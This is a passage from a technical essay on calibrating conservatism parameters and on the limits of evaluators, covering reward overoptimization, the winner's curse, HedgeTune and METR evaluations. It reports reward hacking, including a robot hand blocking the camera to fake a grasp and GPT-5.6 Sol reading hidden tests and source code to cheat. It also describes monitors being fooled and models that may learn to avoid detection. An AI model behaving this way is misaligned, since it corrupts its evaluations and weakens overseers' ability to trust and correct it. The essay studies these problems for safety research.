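The pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues moves the caution from the policy into the reward model. Their method, PET, takes an ordinary reward model r and trains it further to minimize

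$$V_r(\pi_n) - V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + w\,L(r).$$

Here π_n is best-of-n sampling against r, π_ref is a reference model trained on the example responses, V_r is the average score that r gives a policy, and L(r) measures how badly r predicts recorded human preferences. The first two terms lower the scores of responses that a search would select, relative to those from the reference model. The last term keeps r from lowering them without regard to the recorded preferences. A policy can then maximize r with no KL penalty.

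The weight w is the new conservatism parameter, and a smaller w is more pessimistic. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a particular value,

$$w = \frac{\sqrt{N}\,(1+e^{R})^2}{2\sqrt{6\,\log(K/\delta)}},$$

where N is the number of recorded comparisons, scores lie between −R and R, K measures the size of the class of reward models, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With this w, the result performs nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover, given enough data.

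This looks like an exception to step 1, because the formula gives a setting without comparing settings by harm. Human judgments enter only through the recorded preferences. But the theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to the class of models, and the formula is very sensitive to R. Raising R from 1 to 5 multiplies w by about 1,600. Xu and colleagues didn't use the formula in their experiments. They set 1/w to 0.1, following earlier work on direct preference optimization, a training method that itself relies on KL regularization. Their setting therefore still depends on any tuning behind that earlier value.

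PET has a second setting, the n in best-of-n. Xu and colleagues used 64 because of limited computing power, and values from 16 to 128 gave similar results with no clear trend. An AI judge compared the trained models' summaries with human ones. Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model won 7.2% of the comparisons, and the policy trained on the pessimistic one won 40.8%. With a KL penalty, they won 40.2% and 36.0%, respectively. Pessimism clearly replaced the penalty, but it beat an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty by only 0.6 points.

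*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) keeps the KL penalty but applies it selectively. It trains image generators on narrow proxies, such as whether software can read the text in a picture, and penalizes only the roughly 10% of images whose proxy scores look least trustworthy. It finds these by comparing each image's ranking within its batch on the proxy with its average ranking on two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy, but on average only 25% on the other two models, gets an uncertainty score of 0.70 and probably a penalty.

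The table gives the team's results for two proxies, text accuracy and how well the picture matches a description of several objects. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training. The first two trained models omit a common rescaling of rewards that they found made the problem worse.

| | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Match to description | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
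| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Penalty on every image, κ = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO, κ = 0.04 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO reaches the proxy scores of unpenalized training and keeps most of the quality, although its HPSv3 score on the second task is below the starting model's. Two of the study's five quality measures are less independent than HPSv3 because they are also the models that decide which images to penalize.

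GARDO keeps κ and adds several settings. He et al. chose the two extra reward models because they take little compute to run. They report that penalizing about 10% of images is enough to prevent reward hacking, and nobody could reach that conclusion about quality from the proxy alone. The same κ also has a different effect when most images are not penalized. On a task that required drawing a specified number of objects, applying κ = 0.04 to every image held accuracy to 0.41, while GARDO reached 0.77.

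GARDO also resets its reference model to the current model whenever the KL divergence passes a preset threshold, or after a preset number of training steps. He and colleagues do this because a fixed reference increasingly holds back learning as training continues. But if an output can become ten times likelier between resets, it can become 1,000 times likelier over three such periods, so the penalty no longer limits the distance from the original model. When they extended training on text from 600 to 1,400 steps, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96 and HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51. The drop is small, and one run can't show whether the resets caused it.

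He and colleagues also tried something close to the recommendation in step 4 of the objection. They already had two extra evaluators, so they trained a model directly on a weighted sum, with 80% of the weight on text accuracy and 10% on each evaluator, and no KL penalty. This model was much slower than GARDO to learn to render text. That is weak evidence against optimizing the evaluators directly, since a model trained on three goals will usually make slower progress on any one of them.

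## Why an evaluator that can compare settings may still be a bad objective

He et al. tried training on the extra evaluators directly, but their experiment was too small to be a good test of step 3, which holds that an evaluator good enough to compare settings is good enough to serve as the objective. The winner's curse, the tendency for the best-scored of many options to be overrated, is a stronger reason to doubt step 3. This effect is mild when a designer compares a few settings and much stronger when a system searches through outputs.

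### The size of the winner's curse

Suppose the evaluator's score for an output equals the output's true value plus an error, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A designer compares ten equally good settings, using the average score of 400 outputs from each. Each average has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05. The largest of ten independent standard normal errors is 1.54 on average, so the winning setting looks better than it is by an average of 1.54 × 0.05, or about 0.08.

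Now the designer makes the same evaluator the objective, and a system searches a million equally good outputs for the highest score. The largest of a million errors is 4.9 on average, and no averaging reduces it, so the winner looks 4.9 better than it is. That is about 60 times the inflation in the comparison of settings. A factor of 20 comes from the loss of averaging, and only a factor of about 3 comes from the larger number of options. In general, the best of K options with error e has a score inflated by at most

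$$e\sqrt{2\ln K},$$

which grows very slowly with K. Even for the 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens it is only about 21 when e = 1.

The worst case is when all the options are equally good, because the winner's whole lead is then error. For options that differ, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) uses a standard formula. If true values have standard deviation s and the evaluator's errors have standard deviation e, a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the winner's lead over the average is real. For ten settings with s = 0.1 and e = 0.05, the fraction is 80%. For single outputs with s = 1 and e = 1, it is half. The best-scored of a million such outputs scores about 6.9 above average, but its true value is only about 3.4 above average.

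This helps the objector. Under these assumptions the evaluator scores the selected output at twice its true value, but searching against it still finds very good outputs. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that someone who only wants to choose well doesn't need an accurate estimate of the winner's value, since the choice alone determines the true outcome. An inflated score does damage when the designer checks it against a fixed limit on harm. Showing that an evaluator that compares settings well can still be a bad objective requires errors that are worse behaved than independent, normally distributed ones.

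### Errors that averaging removes and search finds

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n when the score is a bounded true value plus an independent error. With normal errors, the true value of the selected output keeps rising toward the best possible as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose large values are more common, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the average of an unselected output, because an extreme score is then evidence of an extreme error and almost nothing else.

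Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard example of heavy-tailed errors. Its standard deviation is 1.73, so the average of 400 errors has a standard error of 0.087, and the best of ten equally good settings looks better than it is by roughly 0.13. An evaluator with these errors can still compare settings reasonably well, but a long enough search against it does no better than picking an output at random. Step 3 is false for this evaluator even though its errors are independent of everything else.

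Gui and colleagues checked the theory on simulated data with n up to 512. In every simulation with strongly heavy-tailed errors (six degrees of freedom or fewer), true value peaked and then fell as n grew. With normal errors that were larger for worse outputs, it fell in four of six cases, and in the worst of them the selected output was worse than a random pick. In one failing case the scores still had a rank accuracy (a measure of how well they order outputs) of 0.83, so an evaluator can do well on the usual test and still fail as an objective.

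A blind spot is worse than heavy tails because it can also spoil the comparison of settings. Suppose again that errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, but that one output in 1,000 has a confident tone that adds 6 points to the evaluator's score and nothing to the true value. A search over a million outputs includes about 1,000 of these. The highest-scoring of them gets about 9.2 and the highest-scoring of the rest about 4.9, so the search nearly always returns a confident output, whatever its flaws.

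The effect on the comparison of settings depends on the proxy. If the proxy's scores don't depend on tone, every setting's average rises by 0.006 and their order stays the same. If the proxy also overrates confident outputs and ranks them at the top, best-of-100 returns one 9.5% of the time and its average rises by 0.57, about seven times the inflation from noise. Judging 40,000 outputs per setting instead of 400 would cut the noise by a factor of ten but would not change the 0.57.

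The usual checks on an evaluator also don't reliably expose a blind spot. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) contains a constructed case in which the model is accurate on average, the data come from random assignment, and the analyst splits the sample, but the recommended treatment has no benefit. This happens because the optimization moves to a region that contributes little to the model's average accuracy.

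In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this. They call a measure a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and hackable if optimizing it leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In their traffic simulation, a few automated cars drive among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as all the cars drive roughly as people do. When the automated cars learned to maximize average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under the base policy. They saw the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in a language model trained on human preferences.

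### How HedgeTune finds the peak

The best worked-out method for setting a parameter from an evaluator's scores is HedgeTune, the algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues. It uses the fact that best-of-n depends on the proxy only through its ranking. Give each output a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy score, and let v(u) be the average true value of outputs at that percentile. Best-of-n returns the output at percentile u only if the other n − 1 draws fall below it, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could be that output. So the expected true value is

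$$V(n) = \int_0^1 v(u)\, n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition that HedgeTune solves:

$$\int_0^1 v(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive above the percentile e^(−1/n) and negative below it, and the weights on the two sides cancel. The integral is therefore positive, and raising n is worthwhile, as long as the weighted average of true value is higher above that percentile than below it. That percentile is about the 90th for n = 10 and the 99th for n = 100.

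In the earlier toy example, v(u) = u up to the 99.9th percentile and 0 above it. The condition reduces to n(n + 1) = 999.5, which gives n = 31, the peak found before.

The formula contains only v(u), an average over all outputs at a given proxy percentile, so the evaluator can be wrong about particular outputs as long as its errors average out among outputs that the proxy ranks alike. It also only has to judge outputs that the base policy produced. A search against the evaluator can exploit its errors on individual outputs and can reach outputs that the base policy didn't produce, so step 3 needs a much more reliable evaluator.

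HedgeTune also relies on the theorem, too broad as stated, that true value has at most one turning point. The proof uses a result about how often an average over a fixed function can change sign, but applies it to a function that itself changes with n. Gui and colleagues prove a version that holds. An extra draw changes the result only if the current winner is below some percentile and the new draw is above it, so

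$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\,dv(u).$$

They deduce that V has no more turning points than v, so best-of-n can smooth out bumps in v but can't add any. If v has a single peak, a designer can therefore stop increasing n at the first value that brings no improvement.

Otherwise, solving for the root can return the worst setting. Suppose v(u) = 0.5 + u − 1.5u¹⁰ + 1.5u¹⁰⁰, which dips near the top and recovers at the very top. V is 0.88 at n = 1, rises to 0.95 at n = 3, falls to 0.69 at n = 28 and reaches 1.38 at n = 1,000. The condition has two solutions, near 2.5 and 28, and an algorithm could return 28, where V is lowest. Calculating V for every n from the same labelled outputs takes little compute and avoids the problem, at least for n up to the number of labelled outputs per question.

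### The HedgeTune experiments and what they leave out

Khalaf and colleagues tested the method in two ways. In a controlled test, they generated 60,000 summaries of one post with a small language model and scored them with a second small model, which served as the proxy. They defined the true score to equal the proxy score except among the top-scoring summaries, where it fell as the proxy score rose. As n grew, the true score of the chosen summary rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peak. When the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of summaries, a softer version of best-of-n, tuned with HedgeTune, achieved a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onward.

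In a more realistic test, an established reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true score, and much smaller proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 of its labels. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions. The tuned settings reached the peak of the true score when there was one. The base policy was the best setting when the proxy conflicted with the true score throughout.

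In both tests, the scores used to tune HedgeTune were also the scores that defined success, so the experiments show that the method finds the peak of the curve it is given, but they can't show how a flawed evaluator changes that curve. Khalaf and colleagues call the need for true scores a main limitation, although the method needs them only for a "one-time calibration". They suggest getting these scores from a language model judge, or from a stronger reward model that costs too much to run all the time.

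The cost argument is good, and it weakens step 4 as well as step 3. A designer can label 10,000 outputs once, but using the same judge to select in best-of-31 would take 310,000 judgments for every 10,000 requests. If the judge is too expensive to run on every candidate, the parameter is still useful, even if the judge is good enough to search against.

But an expensive judge isn't necessarily independent of the proxy. In the toy example, suppose the judge gives each worthless answer the top score half the time and catches it the other half. HedgeTune then picks n = 45 instead of 31, and the average true value falls only from 0.94 to 0.93 because the curve is fairly flat there. If the judge shares the proxy's blind spot completely, the calibration recommends the largest n available. So in this example, even a quite poor judge can be useful if some of its mistakes differ from the proxy's.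 The example doesn't show whether people or models can judge harm that well.

Gui and colleagues come closer to testing a calibration on real errors. They used public data in which 13 reward models had scored 32 answers to each question in five subjects where a program can check the answers. For each pairing of a reward model with a subject, they used half the data to choose a cap on n and the other half to test it. The top-scored eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 pairings, all in programming. One reward model did best at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 points of accuracy by n = 32, and for three others any selection made the programs worse. Compared with always using n = 32, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points in those six pairings and by 0.9 points across all 65.

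These results support calibration, since a setting chosen on some questions worked on others. They also suggest that overoptimization at modest n is fairly rare where checking is possible, though they don't cover n above 32. But calling the calibration "one-time" is optimistic. When the same team gave a reward model the answers to maths problems without the questions, the best n fell from 64 to 4. Hiding the question but keeping the usual format didn't clearly lower the best n, so the change of format may have caused the drop. A designer who changes the input format, the base policy or the proxy will probably need to calibrate again.

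### An evaluator used as an objective needs its own parameter

An evaluator used as the objective becomes another proxy. The best evidence of what happens next comes from reward models, which developers train to predict which of two answers people prefer and then optimize against.

The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022 varied with the reward model, and larger ones held up better. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and beyond that more data meant higher true scores and less overoptimization. They couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of data, though. They also found that reinforcement learning uses up far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization. Its gold score followed a different curve,

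$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta'\log d),$$

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. A limit on KL divergence calibrated with best-of-n therefore doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a formula for the effect of data. In their model, the true values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, people compare M pairs of answers, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any one question. The policy may move a KL divergence of at most K from the base policy. Its average gain is then at most

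$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit on data comes from the same calculation as the winner's curse. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of that many normal draws is only about σ√(2 log 2pM) above average. This ceiling applies however the comparisons are used. A designer should let K grow in proportion to log(pM), because moving further from the base policy brings no assured gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

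To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained much smaller ones on M of its comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest true score that optimization could reach grew roughly as √log M, which explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. Plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%.

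So a designer who collects more judgments and optimizes against them directly gets a better proxy, and the limit on how far to optimize it rises slowly. Calibration is still necessary, because the formula gives only the rate at which K should grow, and K's value depends on p, which nobody knows. Laidlaw and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their theory, the penalty needed for moving away from the base policy shrinks as the correlation between proxy and true reward gets stronger. An evaluator that correlates well with harm therefore justifies a less conservative setting, but some penalty is still needed unless the correlation is perfect.

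### When recalibration becomes optimization

Repeating a calibration does little harm if only the conservatism parameter changes. A designer who reuses the same outputs every week still chooses among ten settings, so the inflation stays at about 0.08. Repetition becomes a problem when developers also change the reward model, the training data or the instructions between calibrations and keep whatever the evaluator scores higher.

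Suppose the developers try 50 changes, none of which has any true effect. They measure each on the same 400 outputs with a standard error of 0.05, and the measured effects are additive. They keep the 25 or so changes that seem to help, each with an apparent gain of about 0.04, which amounts to searching against the evaluator by hand. The total score rises by 1.0, thirteen times the inflation from choosing among ten settings once, but a fresh set of outputs would show no improvement.

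Hu and Tang measured this effect in systems that improve themselves. A language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school maths problems. It wrote four versions at a time and kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small, reused set of test questions. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions never used for selection. In a study whose design they fixed in advance, the final score on the reused set was 13 to 20 points higher than on the separate questions when the reused set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

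The gap was most misleading when the system had little room to improve. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when a newer model started from instructions that were already good.

| Task | Reused questions | Gain on the reused set | Gain on 600 separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Sorting questions | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Bank queries | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
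| Bank queries | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Each average comes from only four runs, and the experiments measured accuracy rather than harm. But the mechanism doesn't depend on what the evaluator measures, and tests for harm are often small because careful judgments are expensive.

Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a change: statistical tests, a threshold calibrated on pilot runs, and confirming each winner on the other half of the test set. Over whole runs, none did better than keeping whatever scored higher. A larger test set raised the true gain on sorting questions but not on school maths.

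A separate audit worked better. Scoring the original and current instructions on 64 questions not used in selection removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. It took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what selection had used in the runs with 16 questions. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many of the gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions. If developers begin to keep or drop changes according to the audit score, the 64 questions become another selection set, and the developers need new ones for the audit.

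## Whether judging harm is easier than specifying it

Auditing on fresh questions keeps developers from searching against an evaluator, but it can't improve the evaluator's judgment. The first reply to step 3 is that judging harm is easier than specifying it, because people can recognize a bad outcome they could not have described in advance.

### Learning from comparisons

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind built a training method on this idea in 2017. One of their goals was to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip, which is easy to recognize but hard to define in terms of joints and forces. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A network then learned a reward r̂ that would explain the choices, on the assumption that

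$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\hat r(A)}}{e^{\hat r(A)} + e^{\hat r(B)}},$$

where r̂(A) is the total reward over clip A. If A leads by one point, the person should pick it about 73% of the time. The robot learned to maximize r̂ while the person went on comparing new clips. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, were enough to produce backflips. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and the result was clumsier.

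The method also failed in some cases. When all the comparisons came before training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies were very long. In another experiment, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the person watching.

Both sides can use this history. The method turned judgments into an objective, as recommended in step 4, and it worked. But it needed a person to keep judging as the system's behaviour changed, and developers who later applied it to language models usually added a KL penalty.

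In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind turned the approach into a research programme called reward modelling. It assumes that systems can learn what users want accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. Where people can't evaluate the results unaided, researchers would use the same method to train other systems to help them.

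Reward modelling relies on people being able to judge a result without being able to produce it, as a restaurant critic may judge a dish well without being able to cook it. The reply to step 3 needs a slightly different assumption, that people can judge well without being able to write down the rules behind their judgment, which may also be true of the critic.

### Krakovna's criterion

The question for impact measures is whether designers can measure impact without first learning human values. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who works on side effects, doubts that a measure can be both useful and completely value-neutral. Most changes in the world, such as the movement of heat and air molecules, interest no one, and they would dominate a neutral measure. She cares less about neutrality itself than about whether designing an impact measure is easier than the general problem of learning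 human values.

She thinks one existing method plausibly meets this criterion. It infers what people care about from the state of the world before the system acts. If an unbroken vase stands on a floor that people cross every day, they have presumably been walking around it, so the system can learn to avoid breaking it without any human labels.

Another researcher in the same discussion suspected that a workable measure would need a description of the world very close to the one people use when they judge outcomes. Getting it might take about as much human input as learning values, and designers could then learn the values and drop the impact measure. This is nearly step 4 of the objection, and it turns on a comparison of costs. Let C_d be the cost of designing the measure, C_λ the cost of setting the impact weight, and C_v the cost of learning values well enough to optimize them. The impact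 penalty is worth having if

$$C_d + C_\lambda < C_v.$$

Krakovna's criterion includes C_d but omits C_λ, which can be large when the safe range is narrow and each trial is dangerous. C_v is the cost of an evaluator good enough to search against, which is much higher than the cost of comparing settings. Nobody seems to have measured any of the three, so designers can use the criterion to decide what to check, but they can't yet conclude that impact penalties meet it.

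Designers can lower C_d by requiring only that the measure prevent catastrophes. But the system may still cause many smaller harms, so it would be unsuitable for ordinary jobs where those matter.

### Writing a rule, judging an output, judging a policy

The claim that judging is easier than specifying conflates three tasks that take very different amounts of effort: writing a rule that scores outputs automatically, judging a single output, and judging how a whole policy behaves over time.

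Writing rules takes a lot of work even when the task is well defined. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, maintains a set of software tasks that it picked partly because a program can score them. Specialists wrote the original 170 tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228, it removed 15 of the original tasks and revised 53, or 40% in total, mostly because of confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat.

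A short answer can take seconds to judge. Long work is harder, and a judge that is excellent on single actions can be poor on whole runs. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 and catches 80% of harmful ones. In a run of 1,000 harmless actions, it raises at least one false alarm 63% of the time. If ten runs in 1,000 contain a harmful action, the monitor catches about eight of them but also flags about 626 harmless runs, and someone has to read all the flagged runs to tell them apart.

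Judging a policy requires reviewing many outputs. To be 95% sure that a policy does harm in fewer than one in 10,000 outputs, a designer has to review about 30,000 outputs and find no harm, even if every judgment is perfect. This takes 500 hours at a minute per output, or about 15 years of one person's working time if each output is a long piece of work that takes an hour to review.

Some harms also exist only in a policy's overall pattern of decisions. A model that screens loan applications may refuse people from one district far more often than people from another, even if each refusal is defensible. A reviewer who sees one refusal at a time cannot detect this disparity.

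Calibration mostly means judging a policy once for each setting, which is practical mainly when a person can judge each output in a few minutes.

### Wentworth's argument that checking is hard

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the reply is wrong about most things people care about. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy. He expects that a close look at almost any object in his house, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, would turn up flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects work handed to AI systems to have the same problem, with flaws that matter but that nobody thinks to look for.

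His refrigerator example also concerns specification. He says he can't write a test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best one for him by his own long-term values, and that if someone gave him a proof that it was, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values. A commenter replied that when he looks into popular products he mostly finds clever features, and that a buyer with little time only needs something that improves his life. That reply applies fairly well to calibration, since a designer comparing settings needs a good one, not necessarily the best.

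Wentworth also gives a formal reason to doubt that checking is generally easier than finding. The idea comes partly from NP, a class of problems that includes many puzzles and password searches. But NP is defined as the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the idea is close to true by definition there and is weak evidence about other problems. For example, it is trivial to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

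The halting example isn't quite fair, because it compares writing one easy program with checking every possible program. A judge who asks for a program that halts can reject one that is too obscure to follow and ask for another. Computer scientists have also found settings where the usual belief holds. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, formalizes the idea that finding sound statements about a program is harder than checking statements that someone else supplies.

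How easily a judge can check for harm depends on the claim. Anyone who finds a security hole in a program can prove it exists by breaking in, but proving that the program has no holes means ruling them out for every possible input. Defenders of the reply point out that people can usually recognize a flaw once someone else has pointed it out, even in contests where programmers compete to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Sceptics answer that jury trials are unreliable even though each side has a lawyer pointing out the other's mistakes. They add that people wouldn't notice the flaws that are hardest to recognize, so a shortage of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. That is true, but researchers can look for indirect evidence of such flaws by checking whether some known flaws take an hour to confirm, others ten hours and others a hundred.

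Comparing settings relies on the claim that judging harm is easier than specifying it, because the designer counts the harms that reviewers find. Reviewers miss some harms, but their counts still rank the settings correctly if they find a similar share at each one. Suppose a cautious setting produces 10 harms per 1,000 outputs and a bolder one produces 20. Reviewers who find 30% of the harms at both settings count 3 and 6. If the bolder setting's harms are better hidden and reviewers find only 10% of them, they count 3 and 2, and the bolder setting looks safer. Wentworth's argument is a serious problem for calibration only in the second case, where more optimization widens the gap between how good outputs look and how good they are.

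Another of Wentworth's examples favours the reply. One hundred workers each make a part of an expensive product, which works only if every part is right. If each worker gets the part right 99% of the time, the product works only 37% of the time, and a failure raises the chance that a given worker made a mistake from 1% to just 1.6%. It is therefore very hard to judge a worker from the outcome. But a manager can easily see that the product failed, and needs only the two failure rates to compare two ways of running the factory. This works when the factory makes many products, whereas Wentworth has in mind a project that happens once, as the worst accidents do.

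### How well people and models judge long work

METR's process for judging AI work on long tasks is probably the best documented. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes evaluations of about 1,000 runs each, with six attempts at each task. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve cheating, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then check the flagged runs and decide their scores. The runs alone should take about a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software breaks and METR has to restart runs.

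In the same research, METR found that AI agents score substantially lower when people assess their work as a whole than when automatic tests do. Scoring by rule can therefore differ systematically from careful judgment of the same work, and in this case the rule was more lenient.

Model judges can also be easy to fool. METR's June progress report (2026) describes a test in which a researcher played a misbehaving AI model and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the monitors that watch for such behaviour. But the researcher had kept notes and brainstormed in writing, and monitors that could read those would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

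For advanced systems, this is the best argument supporting the reply to step 3. The monitors work because models write out their reasoning, which is informative because developers don't penalize what it reveals. If a developer made the monitor's verdict part of the training objective, training would favor reasoning that looks innocent. Such an evaluator is useful for comparing settings but would stop being useful as an objective.

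Models do worse as judges when there is no clear right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes tests from METR's November update. Models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Models also designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff reportedly found none of them useful. These results are discouraging for reward modelling where AI systems help people evaluate, although the account is second-hand and includes no error rates.

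Error rates for judges are mostly available where the right answer is known, so the evidence looks better than it should. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam criticises AI benchmarks in general for this, because tests that a program can mark favour clear-cut tasks over the messy ones that make up real jobs. The harms that people most want to calibrate against, such as bad advice whose effects take years to appear, are rarely clear-cut.

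### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got three very different results from the same runs. METR's measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted such runs:

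| Runs with detected cheating count as | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

The spread is so wide because METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model that succeeds at 75% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of 32-hour tasks has a horizon of eight hours. If counting cheats as successes triples the odds of success at every length, the model's success rate on eight-hour tasks rises to 75% and its horizon quadruples to 32 hours. If the odds rise ninefold, the rate rises to 90% and the horizon to 128 hours.

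The choice of scoring rule also changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below its more capable Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both. So a dispute about scoring can reverse the order of models as well as change their numbers, which is a problem for the claim that ordering a few settings is easy.

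METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.)

The time horizon measures ability, though, and calibration needs a measure of harm. Suppose a designer tests two settings of a conservatism parameter on coding tasks. The cautious setting solves 50% of them honestly and cheats on 5%, while the bolder one solves 45% honestly and cheats on 30%. The cautious setting scores higher, 50% to 45%, if cheats count as failures. It scores lower, 55% to 75%, if they count as successes, and 53% to 64% if the designer excludes them. But if the designer treats cheating as the harm,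 the rates are 5% and 30%, and they don't depend on how cheats are scored. In METR's case, too, the uncertainty came from deciding what the detected cheating implied about ability.

A count of detected cheating has its own weaknesses. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions affect how often models cheat, so a designer who tests with one set of instructions may see a different rate in use. It also warns that if future models misbehave much less, this might be because they have learned to avoid detection.

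### Where the reply holds

For a few kinds of harm, the objector is right. A program that checks formal proofs accepts only valid ones, so a developer who cares only about validity can use it both to compare settings and as the objective. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, a theoretical paper, shows that a checker for unfinished strings can also make an intractable generation problem tractable. For the 20-token answers in the earlier example, a blind search has about 10⁹⁴ possible answers to try. With a checker that always correctly determines whether a partial answer can still be completed correctly, a search can build the answer one token at a time, using at most 20 × 50,000 checks, or one million.

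Despite the resemblance, software tests aren't such a checker, as Sol's attempts to get at the hidden tests show. Training a model on test results makes it better at both programming and cheating on the tests, and developers still need people to look for the cheating.

The reply holds best when reviewing every output is impractical, the harm happens often enough to be counted, and a careful reviewer can recognize it in a single case and demonstrate it to others. Examples include cheating on coding tasks, security holes, and false statements that a reader can look up. Harms that reviewers find by reading a model's reasoning also qualify, as long as nobody trains the model on the reviewers' verdicts.

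It holds much less well where people disagree about the standard, as with the quality of an argument or the choice of a research direction, and where the damage appears years later. It also gives little help with accidents too rare or too costly to observe, since a designer can't count them at each setting. (Some harms never reach a judge at all, which is a separate difficulty.)

This boundary will probably matter more as AIs take on longer tasks. METR reported in June that AI agents can finish days or weeks of work where progress is easy to verify, but are much weaker where the work needs strategic judgment. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. A designer who can judge the harm in a model's short answer may need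 weeks to judge the same model's work on a long project.

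## How precise the calibration has to be

Careful judgment takes so much work that many designers will get only a rough value for a conservatism parameter. Another reply to the circularity objection is that a rough value is often enough. How often depends on what a designer has to know to set each parameter and on how bad the consequences of a mistake would be.

| Parameter | What the designer has to estimate | How the estimate gives a setting |
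|---|---|---|
| Quantile q, likelihood-ratio bound β | How often the base policy does harm | q = base harm rate ÷ acceptable rate; β = 1/q |
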